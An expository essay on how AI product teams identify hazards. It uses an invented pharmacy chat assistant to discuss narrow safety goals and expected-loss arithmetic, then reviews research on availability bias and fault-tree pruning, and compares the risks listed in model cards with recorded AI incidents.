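# Narrow Safety Goals and Broad Hazard Identification in AI Product Development

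## Hazards, harms and what a safety goal leaves out

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) into products that answer health questions, sort job applications, write software and place orders, and these products can hurt people. A team's safety goal states which harms it commits to preventing, and the team usually sets it before release. The team supports this goal with a hazard list, a written record of what could go wrong, which it uses to design tests and safeguards. Hazard identification means finding and recording these hazards before anyone rates or reduces them. If the list leaves out many hazards, even excellent safety work in the later steps can miss much of the harm.

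A harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. If a chat assistant sometimes misstates medicine doses, giving wrong doses is the hazard and a poisoned child is the harm. The risk depends on how often children would be poisoned and how badly. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who write technical standards, uses nearly the same definitions but leaves damage to institutions out of its definition of harm.

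AI developers do not always use the words this way. The industry consortium MLCommons uses "hazard" in its safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), to mean a category of content in a model's replies. It did not develop these categories to assess the risk of actual harm, so a model could do well on every AILuminate hazard while a product built on it sends a customer the wrong tablets.

The word "safe" can mislead in a similar way. ISO/IEC define it as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". Many people take it to mean protection from all hazards, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a team can honestly call its product safe because it has recognised few hazards.

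### From the list to the launch

Suppose a pharmacy chain is building a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines and can order repeat prescriptions. The team's first safety goal covers only toxic language and dangerous instructions. One hazard on the team's list is that the assistant explains how to extract an illegal drug from a cold remedy.

That entry leads to a lot of work. Someone writes a policy that allows the assistant to say what the remedy contains and how to take it, but not to explain how to separate the ingredients. Engineers turn the policy into an evaluation, a repeatable test of the product's behaviour, using several hundred open or disguised requests for extraction instructions. They also arrange red teaming, in which people or other models look for weak points by trying to make the assistant break the rule. The team responds to the failures by adding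 a safeguard, such as a filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it. The product manager then makes the test a blocking evaluation, which the assistant must pass before release. After launch, the filter counts attempts, and a pharmacist reads a sample of them every week.

Large AI developers have release rules of roughly this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version of Meta's framework under which the company does not release a model that reaches "high" risk and stops development of one that reaches "critical" risk. Amazon's framework bars public deployment of a model past certain capability thresholds until the company has put mitigations in place. Such rules can stop a launch only because of risks that the framework names.

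*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety engineers in older industries begin by scoping the system and identifying its hazards, keep a hazard log of those that need mitigation, and assign actions for each. A named owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk, or spend more to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to trace controls for each hazard through development, deployment and afterwards. They criticise developers who argue that a system is safe to release mainly because tests at the end found no problems.

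Suppose the pharmacy assistant reorders a medicine that the customer's doctor has stopped. Its reply is polite and contains no dangerous instruction, so neither half of the safety goal applies. No policy covers stopped medicines, and no test prompt mentions one, so the assistant passes the blocking evaluation. The filter checks the wording of the reply and does not flag it. Monitoring counts insults and extraction attempts, so the mistake would come to light only through a complaint about a delivery, if at all. No owner has knowingly accepted the residual risk, because nobody recorded it.

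The problems that red teaming finds depend heavily on the instructions testers receive. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk area. They then ran simulations that kept the same AI attacker and varied its instructions. Naming a different risk area changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". The simulations used no human testers and measured success against named harms, so this conclusion rests more on how such exercises work than on the attack counts. It is still hard to dispute, because a tester told to provoke insults has little reason to check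 a prescription record.

### What remains after the safeguards

A short formula shows what an incomplete list costs. For each hazard, let p be the probability that it leads to harm in some period, such as the first year, and s the severity of that harm in a common unit. Let m be the share of the loss that safeguards remove, whether they make the harm rarer or milder. ISO/IEC speak only of a "combination" of probability and severity. Multiplying them is the simplest choice, and the definition of risk in *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed framework for assessing AI risk, is also a product of probability and impact. An unlisted hazard has no safeguard of its own, so its whole loss stays:

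**Remaining expected loss = Σ p × s × (1 − m) over listed hazards + Σ p × s over unlisted hazards**

Suppose that the pharmacy assistant would carry an expected loss of 100 without safeguards, and that hazards on the list account for 60 of it. Both the assistant and the figures are invented.

| What the team does | Original list | Newly listed | Still unlisted | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
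| First version, m = 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 40 | 46 |
| Improves its safeguards to m = 0.99 | 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 40.6 |
| Keeps m = 0.9 and adds hazards worth 20, at m = 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 36 |

Raising the effectiveness of safeguards on the original list from 0.9 to 0.99 means removing nine-tenths of the loss that still gets past them. That is usually hard, and it saves 5.4, whereas mediocre safeguards on the new entries save 10. Even perfect safeguards on the original list could not bring the total loss below 40.

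The result depends on how much of the loss the original list covers. If it had covered 95 of the 100, the first version would leave 14.5. Better safeguards would reduce that to 5.95, while listing everything else at m = 0.5 would reduce it only to 12. A narrow goal can therefore be right when the list already covers most of the loss. However, a team can estimate the first sum from its own tests but cannot estimate the second that way.

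The formula also omits safeguards that work on hazards nobody listed. A pharmacist who approves every order may well catch the stopped medicine. A staged release to a small group of users, which Bengio and colleagues include among the ways to limit exposure, also limits the damage from unlisted hazards. If general measures like these removed a quarter of the loss from unlisted hazards, the first version would leave a loss of 36 instead of 46, the same as the longer list achieves.

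Hazards also interact, which a plain sum ignores. ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk can create another, intolerable risk. For example, a filter that blocks all talk of overdoses might block a parent whose child has just swallowed a packet of tablets. The team would record a higher m for dangerous instructions, while p rose for a hazard that may not be on the list. Feakins and colleagues give an example from model training, where a developer that uses human feedback to make a model refuse weapons questions may have to accept that it flatters users more.

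The formula works better for the risks of a pharmacy assistant than for existential catastrophe, because it fails when severities are very large. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to call for an infinite severity, and one such term would outweigh all the others.

### What "broad" can mean

A team can broaden a hazard list by adding kinds of harm, affected people, situations of use or causes, but expanding one of these does not necessarily expand the others. For example, a list may include a hundred kinds of toxic sentence and still cover only harm to the customer using the product.

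In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) took their central idea from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. By their account, Clarke's "failure of imagination" means picturing the future too simply to capture how complex it turns out to be. They looked for such failures in 35 papers from NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference that had asked authors to describe the possible bad consequences of their research. Some authors treated "harm" as an obstacle to deploying the technology, or as something that happens only in war or mass disaster. Others attributed bad intentions only to users, not developers, or held that theoretical work was exempt. A few did better, and one statement discussed the crowd workers who might lose income because of the method.

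The people affected by a product are often neither its users nor its developers. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention the academic whom students rate on a website and the musician whose work a streaming service ranks. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Dora, an automated voice assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner, which can make care worse for patients. The pharmacy assistant could have the same effect on the chain's pharmacists, who don't use it.

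People use a product in more and more situations after its release. Developers first built general sentiment classifiers, which judge the mood of a text, to assess product reviews. Boyarskaya and colleagues note that people later used them to predict suicidal intent. ISO/IEC tell standards writers to anticipate some of these uses by considering "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including the predictable behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. For the pharmacy, that might mean considering a husband who orders through his wife's account.

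Causes matter because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Fearnley and colleagues illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram, which places an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with controls in between. In their example, the event is toxic output from a chatbot, and one cause is poor monitoring by the developer. The controls include adversarial testing, which might prevent the event, and usage limits, which might soften the consequences. A wrong repeat order could likewise start with an attacker, an out-of-date record or a customer who mixes up two similar drug names, and a team that has thought only of attackers will have guarded against only one of these causes.

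It is less clear how much a lack of imagination explains short lists of harms. Boyarskaya and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. They report themes with sample quotations but no counts, and they studied researchers writing about papers, not teams shipping products. Availability bias, the tendency to judge danger by how easily examples come to mind, may also contribute, as may incentives. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. A team might imagine many other harms and still leave them out because nobody asks about them. Boyarskaya and colleagues also warn that ready-made checklists are often too general for a particular product and may themselves narrow what people think to look for.

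### The dispute over what counts as harm

Adding kinds of harm is the most contested way to broaden a list, because people disagree about which kinds belong to safety. System safety has traditionally concentrated on physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley and colleagues argue that AI makes this focus too narrow, and would add psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. Their evidence includes a case in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to die in reply to a question about households led by grandparents. They also point to social media, where regulators came to treat psychological harm as a safety matter; the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

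Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm from their definition of safety. Systemic harm is damage to whole communities or social structures, such as entrenched discrimination or weaker democratic institutions. It is indirect and slow, and it depends on politics and culture as well as on the product, so engineers struggle to identify it or estimate its risk with existing methods. A definition that covered every undesirable outcome would also overload the discipline and make the meaning of safety less clear. Fearnley and colleagues assign these wider harms to "ethical AI", of which safe AI is one part.

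*AI Harmonics* defines AI harm to include damage to groups, organisations and society. A narrower view, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Catastrophic Conception, is that AI safety mainly concerns catastrophes from future systems. Feakins and colleagues question whether, on that view, a system's pursuit of a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of safety has spread to new kinds of harm and to milder ones, but decline to say whether the change is progress.

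The pharmacy's list of hazards depends on which definition of harm it uses. The traditional definition includes the stopped medicine. Including psychological harm adds a cruel reply to a customer who asks about antidepressants. Only a wider definition clearly includes an assistant that gives worse answers to people who write in a second language, and the Catastrophic Conception might leave the list empty. The objection to including systemic harm is strongest when a harm would take years to appear and has many other causes. It is much weaker for the language problem, which the pharmacy could check in an afternoon by asking the same questions in several languages. A broad definition also does not require the team to fix every hazard. Fearnley and colleagues set a low threshold for psychological harm, but they say a product that carries some risk of it can still be safe if the risk is acceptable.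 A team can make that judgement only about a hazard it has written down.

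## How ease of recall shortens a list of dangers

A team writing its first hazard list for a product that does not exist yet has no accident statistics, so its members write down the dangers they can think of. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how ease of recall affects people's judgement, with questions about letters of the alphabet, causes of death and cars that will not start.

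### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, someone might judge the divorce rate in a town by thinking of divorced acquaintances. They don't need to recall each one, because a sense of how easy that would be is enough, much as people can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it.

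The shortcut usually works because frequent things are generally easier to remember or imagine than rare ones. People are also good at judging how easily things will come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave 42 people seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make in two minutes from a set of nine letters. Across 16 sets, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words people actually produced, close to the maximum of 1. A similar test with categories such as flowers and Russian novelists gave a correlation of 0.93.

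People misjudge how common something is when a factor other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. But words that start with K, such as "kitchen", come to mind more easily than words with K third, such as "ask", and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. In related tests, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

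People can misjudge the makeup of a list even when they have just heard every item on it. In another of the experiments, people heard a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. One group recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

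Many product hazards have never occurred, so nobody can recall an example. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people then imagine a story that leads from the present to the event, and judge the event likely if a plausible story comes easily. People keep these stories simple by varying only the most obvious factors. Once they have a compelling one, they find it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently. At the pharmacy chain from the previous section, a vivid story about a criminal who extracts drug recipes from the assistant could make it harder to think of a dull one about an out-of-date prescription record.

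Tversky and Kahneman based this part of their account on everyday observations and earlier research into how hard people find it to reinterpret a situation, and did not test it by experiment. A mediocre chess player, for example, sees many new possibilities after switching sides of the board. They also cited Kates's 1962 study of flood plains, in which managers seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the upper limit of losses worth worrying about.

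### Forty-one causes of death

Deaths allow a stricter test because governments count them. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues arranged 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease, in 106 pairs. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which cause in each pair killed more people, and how many times more. They regarded the League's members as representative of the best-informed people in the community.

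Both groups could generally pick the deadlier cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. They were much worse at judging the size of the difference. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes, and on average the students estimated that accidents were 25 times as deadly. They also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many people. The League's members picked the right cause somewhat more often than the students did, 77% of the time compared with 71%, but their estimates of the ratios were not significantly better.

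Another 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths directly. As a starting point, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave some of them the true figure for motor vehicle accidents (50,000) and the rest the true figure for electrocution (1,000). The table combines the two groups' average estimates. Its last column shows how many deaths Eugene's daily newspaper reported on 184 days of 1975.

| Cause | Deaths per year | Students' estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
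|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 | 0 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 564 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 506 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 0 |
| Digestive cancers | 95,120 | 3,283 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 12 |

The students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Availability may not be the main reason. Lichtenstein and colleagues also suggest anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. The students who started from 50,000 did give higher estimates for most causes than those who started from 1,000.

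Availability better explains a second pattern, in which the students ranked dramatic causes of death too high and quiet ones too low. They underestimated deaths from homicide, but their figure was still almost four times their figure for diabetes, which killed twice as many people as homicide. Some quiet causes, such as asthma, are also common in nonfatal forms, so people may remember the survivors.

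Newspapers had a similar slant. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which Combs and Slovic compared the Eugene paper with one from New Bedford, Massachusetts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the two papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. People's estimates correlated at about .70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. When Combs and Slovic held the true number of deaths constant, the correlation rose to .89 for one paper and .85 for the other. People's estimates were therefore skewed in the same direction as the coverage. Slovic and colleagues caution that the influence could run either way, since editors may print what readers already consider important.

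News coverage is still lopsided. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares American deaths in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. According to FlowingData's summary, *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), homicide and drug overdoses receive heavy coverage, while heart disease and cancer receive much less. A product team that learns about AI failures mostly from the news may get an equally skewed sample. That would fit red teaming's tendency, noted in the previous section, to cover risks that have caused public controversy.

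People judge frequencies better when their experience is more representative. Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the paired comparisons with common words and with occupations. The students' estimated ratios correlated .90 with the true ratios for words and .81 for occupations, compared with .69 for causes of death. People see thousands of words a day, and those words aren't chosen for being dramatic.

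Warning people about the bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that people rely on what they can easily imagine or remember and on what the media publicise, and asked them to resist this. The students did no better than 22 others who received no warning. The researchers then showed students the earlier wrong answers to 19 pairs and asked for better ones. Students who also received an explanation of the bias, with worked examples, improved on the old answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not. A talk about availability bias at the start of a project is therefore unlikely to improve a hazard list much. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention a more promising approach by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff, who partly reduced the bias by making people work hard to produce specific examples before they estimated anything.

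### The car that will not start

The people in the causes-of-death study were given every cause, whereas a team with a hazard list has only the entries that someone thought to include. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how well people allow for such omissions.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into the kinds of problem that could cause it. Engineers had recently used such trees to assess the safety of nuclear reactors. Fischhoff and colleagues chose a failure any driver would know, a car that does not start, delaying the trip by at least a minute. Their full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh labeled "all other problems".

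The researchers showed the full tree to 93 students. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, and 26 saw one without battery, fuel and engine. Both pruned trees kept "all other problems", and the researchers warned in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Each student then imagined 100 delayed trips and divided them among the branches on their tree.

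Cars fail for the same reasons whether or not the diagram lists them, so students with a pruned tree should have moved the missing failures into "all other problems". In the first pruned tree, that branch should have held its original .078 plus .195 for starting, .144 for ignition and .051 for mischief, a total of .468, but the students gave it .140.

| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
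|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | .264 | .432 | not shown |
| Starting system | .195 | not shown | .357 |
| Fuel system | .193 | .309 | not shown |
| Ignition system | .144 | not shown | .343 |
| Other engine problems | .076 | .116 | not shown |
| Mischief | .051 | not shown | .073 |
| All other problems | .078 | .140 | .227 |
| *Correct share for "all other"* | *.078* | *.468* | *.611* |

The share of failures assigned to "all other problems" should have grown sixfold, but it did not quite double. It should have risen by .390 but rose by only .062, about a sixth as much. With the second pruned tree, the increase was a little over a quarter of what it should have been. The students spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the share they attributed to the battery rose from about a quarter of all failures to more than two-fifths.

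Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree assigned .060 to "all other problems". The 16 who saw the first pruned tree assigned it .215, when they should have assigned .441. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as laypeople, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing failures to that category, compared with the students' 16% on the same tree. These groups are small, though, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing failures.

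A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. If the same thing happens with hazard lists, a team with a short list will test too few hazards and also think its product is safer than a team with a longer list would.

The amount of detail mattered much less. People gave a branch about as much weight when the tree merely mentioned it as when the tree set out all its sub-causes. This suggests that a one-line entry in a hazard list, such as "reorders a medicine the doctor has stopped", may gain much of the attention that a full page would. But people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two branches instead of one.

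### Why missing branches get so little weight

Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, uses the term pruning bias for this failure to transfer weight to "all other problems". Availability is an obvious explanation, because people think of ignition faults when they read "ignition" but of very little when they read "all other problems". There are at least two rival explanations, however, and under one of them the students' judgments would be quite sensible.

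Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested ease of recall and two rival explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity arises when a cause fits more than one branch. A corroded cable could belong under the battery or the starting system, so someone whose tree lacks a starting branch might reasonably count it as a battery problem. The credibility explanation is that people may assume whoever drew the tree knew about cars and would have shown all the major causes, so they could fairly infer that the "all other" branch is small.

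To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was. In separate tasks, they observed which causes people could generate and how people sorted causes into categories. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but credibility accounted for none of the missing weight. Biased availability was the broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever causes or categories were unclear. This suggests that telling people to trust a list's author less would not be enough to make them consider the hazards it omits.

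In the first of Ofir's four experiments, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. This agrees with the mechanics' figures.

In the second experiment, people who had to generate more reasons for failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those who had to generate fewer. Producing many reasons felt difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. The last two experiments indicated that people with less knowledge judged by how easy recall felt, while people with more knowledge judged by what they had recalled.

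Ofir's result complicates the advice to make people work hard at producing examples. A newcomer who struggles to add a twentieth hazard may conclude that the list is nearly finished, when they have only run out of ideas. An experienced pharmacist who struggles in the same way is more likely to look at the twenty hazards themselves. Facilitators often end a brainstorming session when people run out of ideas, which is a poor stopping rule for a group of novices.

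### How naming a danger changes its weight

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such effects. In standard probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different ones. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When people compare two possibilities A and B, their judgement follows this formula:

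**P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))**

The theory adds a rule about categories. If someone divides A into named parts A₁ and A₂, the support for A as a whole is no greater than the sum for its parts:

**s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)**

Tversky and Koehler use the term "unpacking" for listing the parts of a general category by name. Unpacking tends to raise the total probability people assign to the category, because each name reminds them of evidence that the general label did not.

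Suppose the pharmacy team asks whether the assistant's first serious incident will come from a hazard on the team's list or from "anything else". If the listed hazards have a support of 6 and "anything else" has a support of 2, the team judges the chance of an unlisted cause to be 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%.

A colleague now unpacks "anything else". Reordering a stopped medicine has a support of 2, confusing two similar drug names has 1, ordering through a spouse's account has 1, and whatever remains has 1. These add up to 5, so the judged chance becomes 5 / (5 + 6), or about 45%, even though the assistant has not changed and nobody has learned anything new about it.

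The colleague could go further and split the stopped medicine into medicines stopped by a family doctor, by a hospital and by the patient. Each might have a support of 1, which would raise the total to 6 and the judged chance to 50%. If the true chance were 35%, the team's estimate would have gone from too low to too high. Unpacking the listed hazards as well would lower it again. Naming parts corrects one error but can introduce another, and the method has no rule for when to stop.

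The fault-tree figures give a rough idea of how strong the effect can be. On the full tree, students attributed .533 of the failures to the three branches that the first pruned tree would keep and .468 to everything else. On the pruned tree, those shares were .857 and .140. If support for the three visible branches stayed the same, naming the other failures multiplied their support by more than five. The gain from splitting a branch that was already visible was only 30%, so a team probably gains more from naming a new kind of hazard than from dividing an old one.

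Tversky and Koehler report that unpacking affects judgements of probability more than judgements of frequency. Asking "how many of the next 100 incidents?" instead of "how likely?" may therefore help, but it is unlikely to remove the bias. Fischhoff and colleagues asked their students about 100 delayed trips and still found a large bias.

The formula is only an approximation. It implies that the judged probabilities of the two answers in a two-way choice add up to exactly 1. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1 and proposed an extension of the theory. The broader finding, that a more detailed description can raise a judged probability, does not depend on the exact formula.

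Naming a danger can also make people fear it more than they should. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, raised the remote possibility that a newly created organism might escape. They soon regretted it, because public discussion made the hypothetical danger seem real. Slovic and colleagues also imagine an engineer who lists every way buried nuclear waste could leak to show how improbable each one is. The audience may leave thinking only about how many ways there are. A long list of hazards without estimates of likelihood could have the same effect on an executive.

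### Forgetting a hazard and underweighting it

Discussions of availability bias often conflate the claim that people fail to think of some hazards with the claim that they give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out, including hazards they could have named if asked. A team might make either mistake without the other. It could think of very few hazards and still set aside half its testing time for surprises, or it could name dozens in a workshop, cut the list to ten for a slide, and plan as though those ten were the only ones.

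The fault-tree experiment supports the second claim, because its subjects underweighted causes they knew about. They didn't have to name any missing causes, and most drivers have surely heard of ignition trouble. Russo and Kolzow's work links the two claims, because they observed which causes people could think of and identified biased availability as the main reason people gave missing causes too little weight.

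The evidence that people fail to think of a hazard at all is weaker. It consists largely of cases collected after the damage was done and Tversky and Kahneman's suggestions about stories. Slovic and colleagues describe several cases involving experts. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for different safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. These cases show that competent engineers overlook serious hazards, but not that ease of recall was the cause, since time pressure, divided responsibility or plain ignorance could have led to the same oversights.

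The two problems need different remedies. If a team cannot think of a hazard, it needs a new source of ideas, such as a pharmacist, a record of past incidents or a method for searching unfamiliar places. If it underweights what is missing, it can reserve time and money for unlisted hazards or use general safeguards, such as having a pharmacist approve every order. Adding a line marked "other" to the list is not enough, because people in the study by Fischhoff and colleagues underweighted what was missing even though the tree included such a line and they were warned that it was incomplete.

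Using a published taxonomy may help with the first problem but worsen the second, because it can act as a pruned tree for any product with hazards outside its categories.

A team's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has either problem. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Almost a third gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, which was false. Experts can be just as overconfident. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the actual height, but none of the ranges did.

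### From drivers and mechanics to AI teams

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, with some mechanics and civic volunteers. Applying the results to teams that build AI products is an inference, and safety specialists have disagreed about a similar inference in their own field.

In *NYTimes*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Squair (2014) argued that the fault-tree studies are relevant to safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is adequately safe. Another member, Patrick Graydon, had objected that the experimenters gave people a tree as an aid to some other task and did not ask them to check it for gaps, as a regulator or an independent assessor would. Squair replied that the bias had persisted among experts. He also cited a 2006 review by Greenwell and colleagues of three published safety cases, all of which left out evidence. One, for European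 airspace, did not address how different geographical areas might interact.

Graydon's objection is good, and Squair's examples only partly answer it. Three flawed safety cases show that gaps can remain after review, but not that pruning bias caused them. An assessor whose job is to find what is missing might well do better than a student who is dividing up 100 failures. But the objection is weaker for an AI team's everyday work. Engineers who receive a finished hazard list usually use it the way the students used the tree, as an aid to another task such as writing tests or dividing up a budget.

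Some other differences favor the team, and some favor the mechanics. A team has weeks instead of minutes, and its members can consult logs, colleagues and customers. Several people with different backgrounds should together recall more than one person would, though the advantage shrinks if they all trained in the same field and read the same news. But the mechanics had spent 15 years with a machine whose faults were well known, and they could have recalled the missing branches from their own repairs. The builders of a new AI product have little comparable experience.

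A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give some teams a full hazard list for a product and others the same list with several major entries removed, then compare how much testing time each team reserves for hazards not on its list. Asking half the teams to look for gaps before they plan their tests would also address Graydon's objection.

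## What developers list compared with the harms that occur

Unlike in the fault-tree experiments, nobody has a right answer for AI products, but researchers can compare the risks that developers write down with the harms that people later report. The largest comparison uses model cards. Others use interviews, surveys and companies' financial filings.

### What model cards list

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model. It describes what the model does, what data it learned from and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models, to see which risks developers foresee.

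Their July 2024 snapshot of the site contained 461,181 cards. They found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics in 64,116 of them, or 14%, compared with 17% in an October 2022 snapshot. Most of the sections contained very little. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left unchanged the site's default template, which asks for the risks. Across all the sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and removing the copies left 2,672 cards.

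The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model, pick out each risk and rewrite it as a short phrase, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". Its output agreed with human annotation 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. They merged near-duplicates, first with software and then by hand, which reduced 3,588 risks to 2,863.

Rao and colleagues sorted the risks into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from research and industry frameworks. GPT-4o classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. The results matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. GPT-4o was right on 83% of the repository's own entries, which people had already labelled. The researchers also used it to classify 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving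 AI. Contributors submit reports, mostly from the news, and volunteer editors group them by incident.

| Category | Developers (37,401 mentions) | Researchers (967 risks) | Recorded incidents (869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
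| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Bias, toxicity and system failures make up 82% of what developers mention but only 51% of the incidents. The widest gap is in malicious use, mostly because fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 14.7% of incidents but only 2.4% of developers' mentions. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos, which imitate real people, to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. One developer of a text-to-video model listed a related risk, "outputs realistic faces", but Rao and colleagues point out that this is too vague to help anyone prevent harm.

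Researchers pay much more attention to misuse than developers do, but their overall mix of risks is not much closer to the mix of incidents. About 30% of the developers' mentions would have to move to a different category to match the incident column, compared with 23% of the researchers' risks. The researchers' share exceeds the incidents' share most for socioeconomic and environmental harm. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis forward-looking because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace.

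### Problems with the developers' column

The developers' percentages count all 37,401 mentions, including those copied from other model cards. Rao and colleagues defend counting copies by arguing that the same risk can also recur in research papers and news reports. But someone who adapts another developer's model and copies its card has not thought about bias independently. There are about 13 mentions for every distinct risk, so a few popular cards could account for much of the developers' column.

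Percentages also hide whether a risk is on a list at all. Suppose a card has nine lines about bias and one about fraud. Fraud makes up only 10% of the mentions, but the developer has still listed it, and a tester could act on it.

The cards and the incidents also cover different things. A card describes a model, usually a language model, before anyone has built a product with it. The incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The developer of a small program that sorts film reviews has no reason to mention robots or deepfakes. Cards are also public, so a company may leave out a risk that appears on its internal hazard list.

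The figures in the incident column depend heavily on how incidents are classified. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) labelled 874 incidents from the same database by hand and allowed more than one label for each. They found reliability and robustness failures in 50.3% of incidents, about twice the share that Rao and colleagues assigned to system failures. Their figure for malicious use, 27.7%, was much closer to Rao's 22.4%. The finding that recorded incidents often involve misuse therefore looks better supported than the finding that developers worry too much about technical failures.

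### What the incident database leaves out

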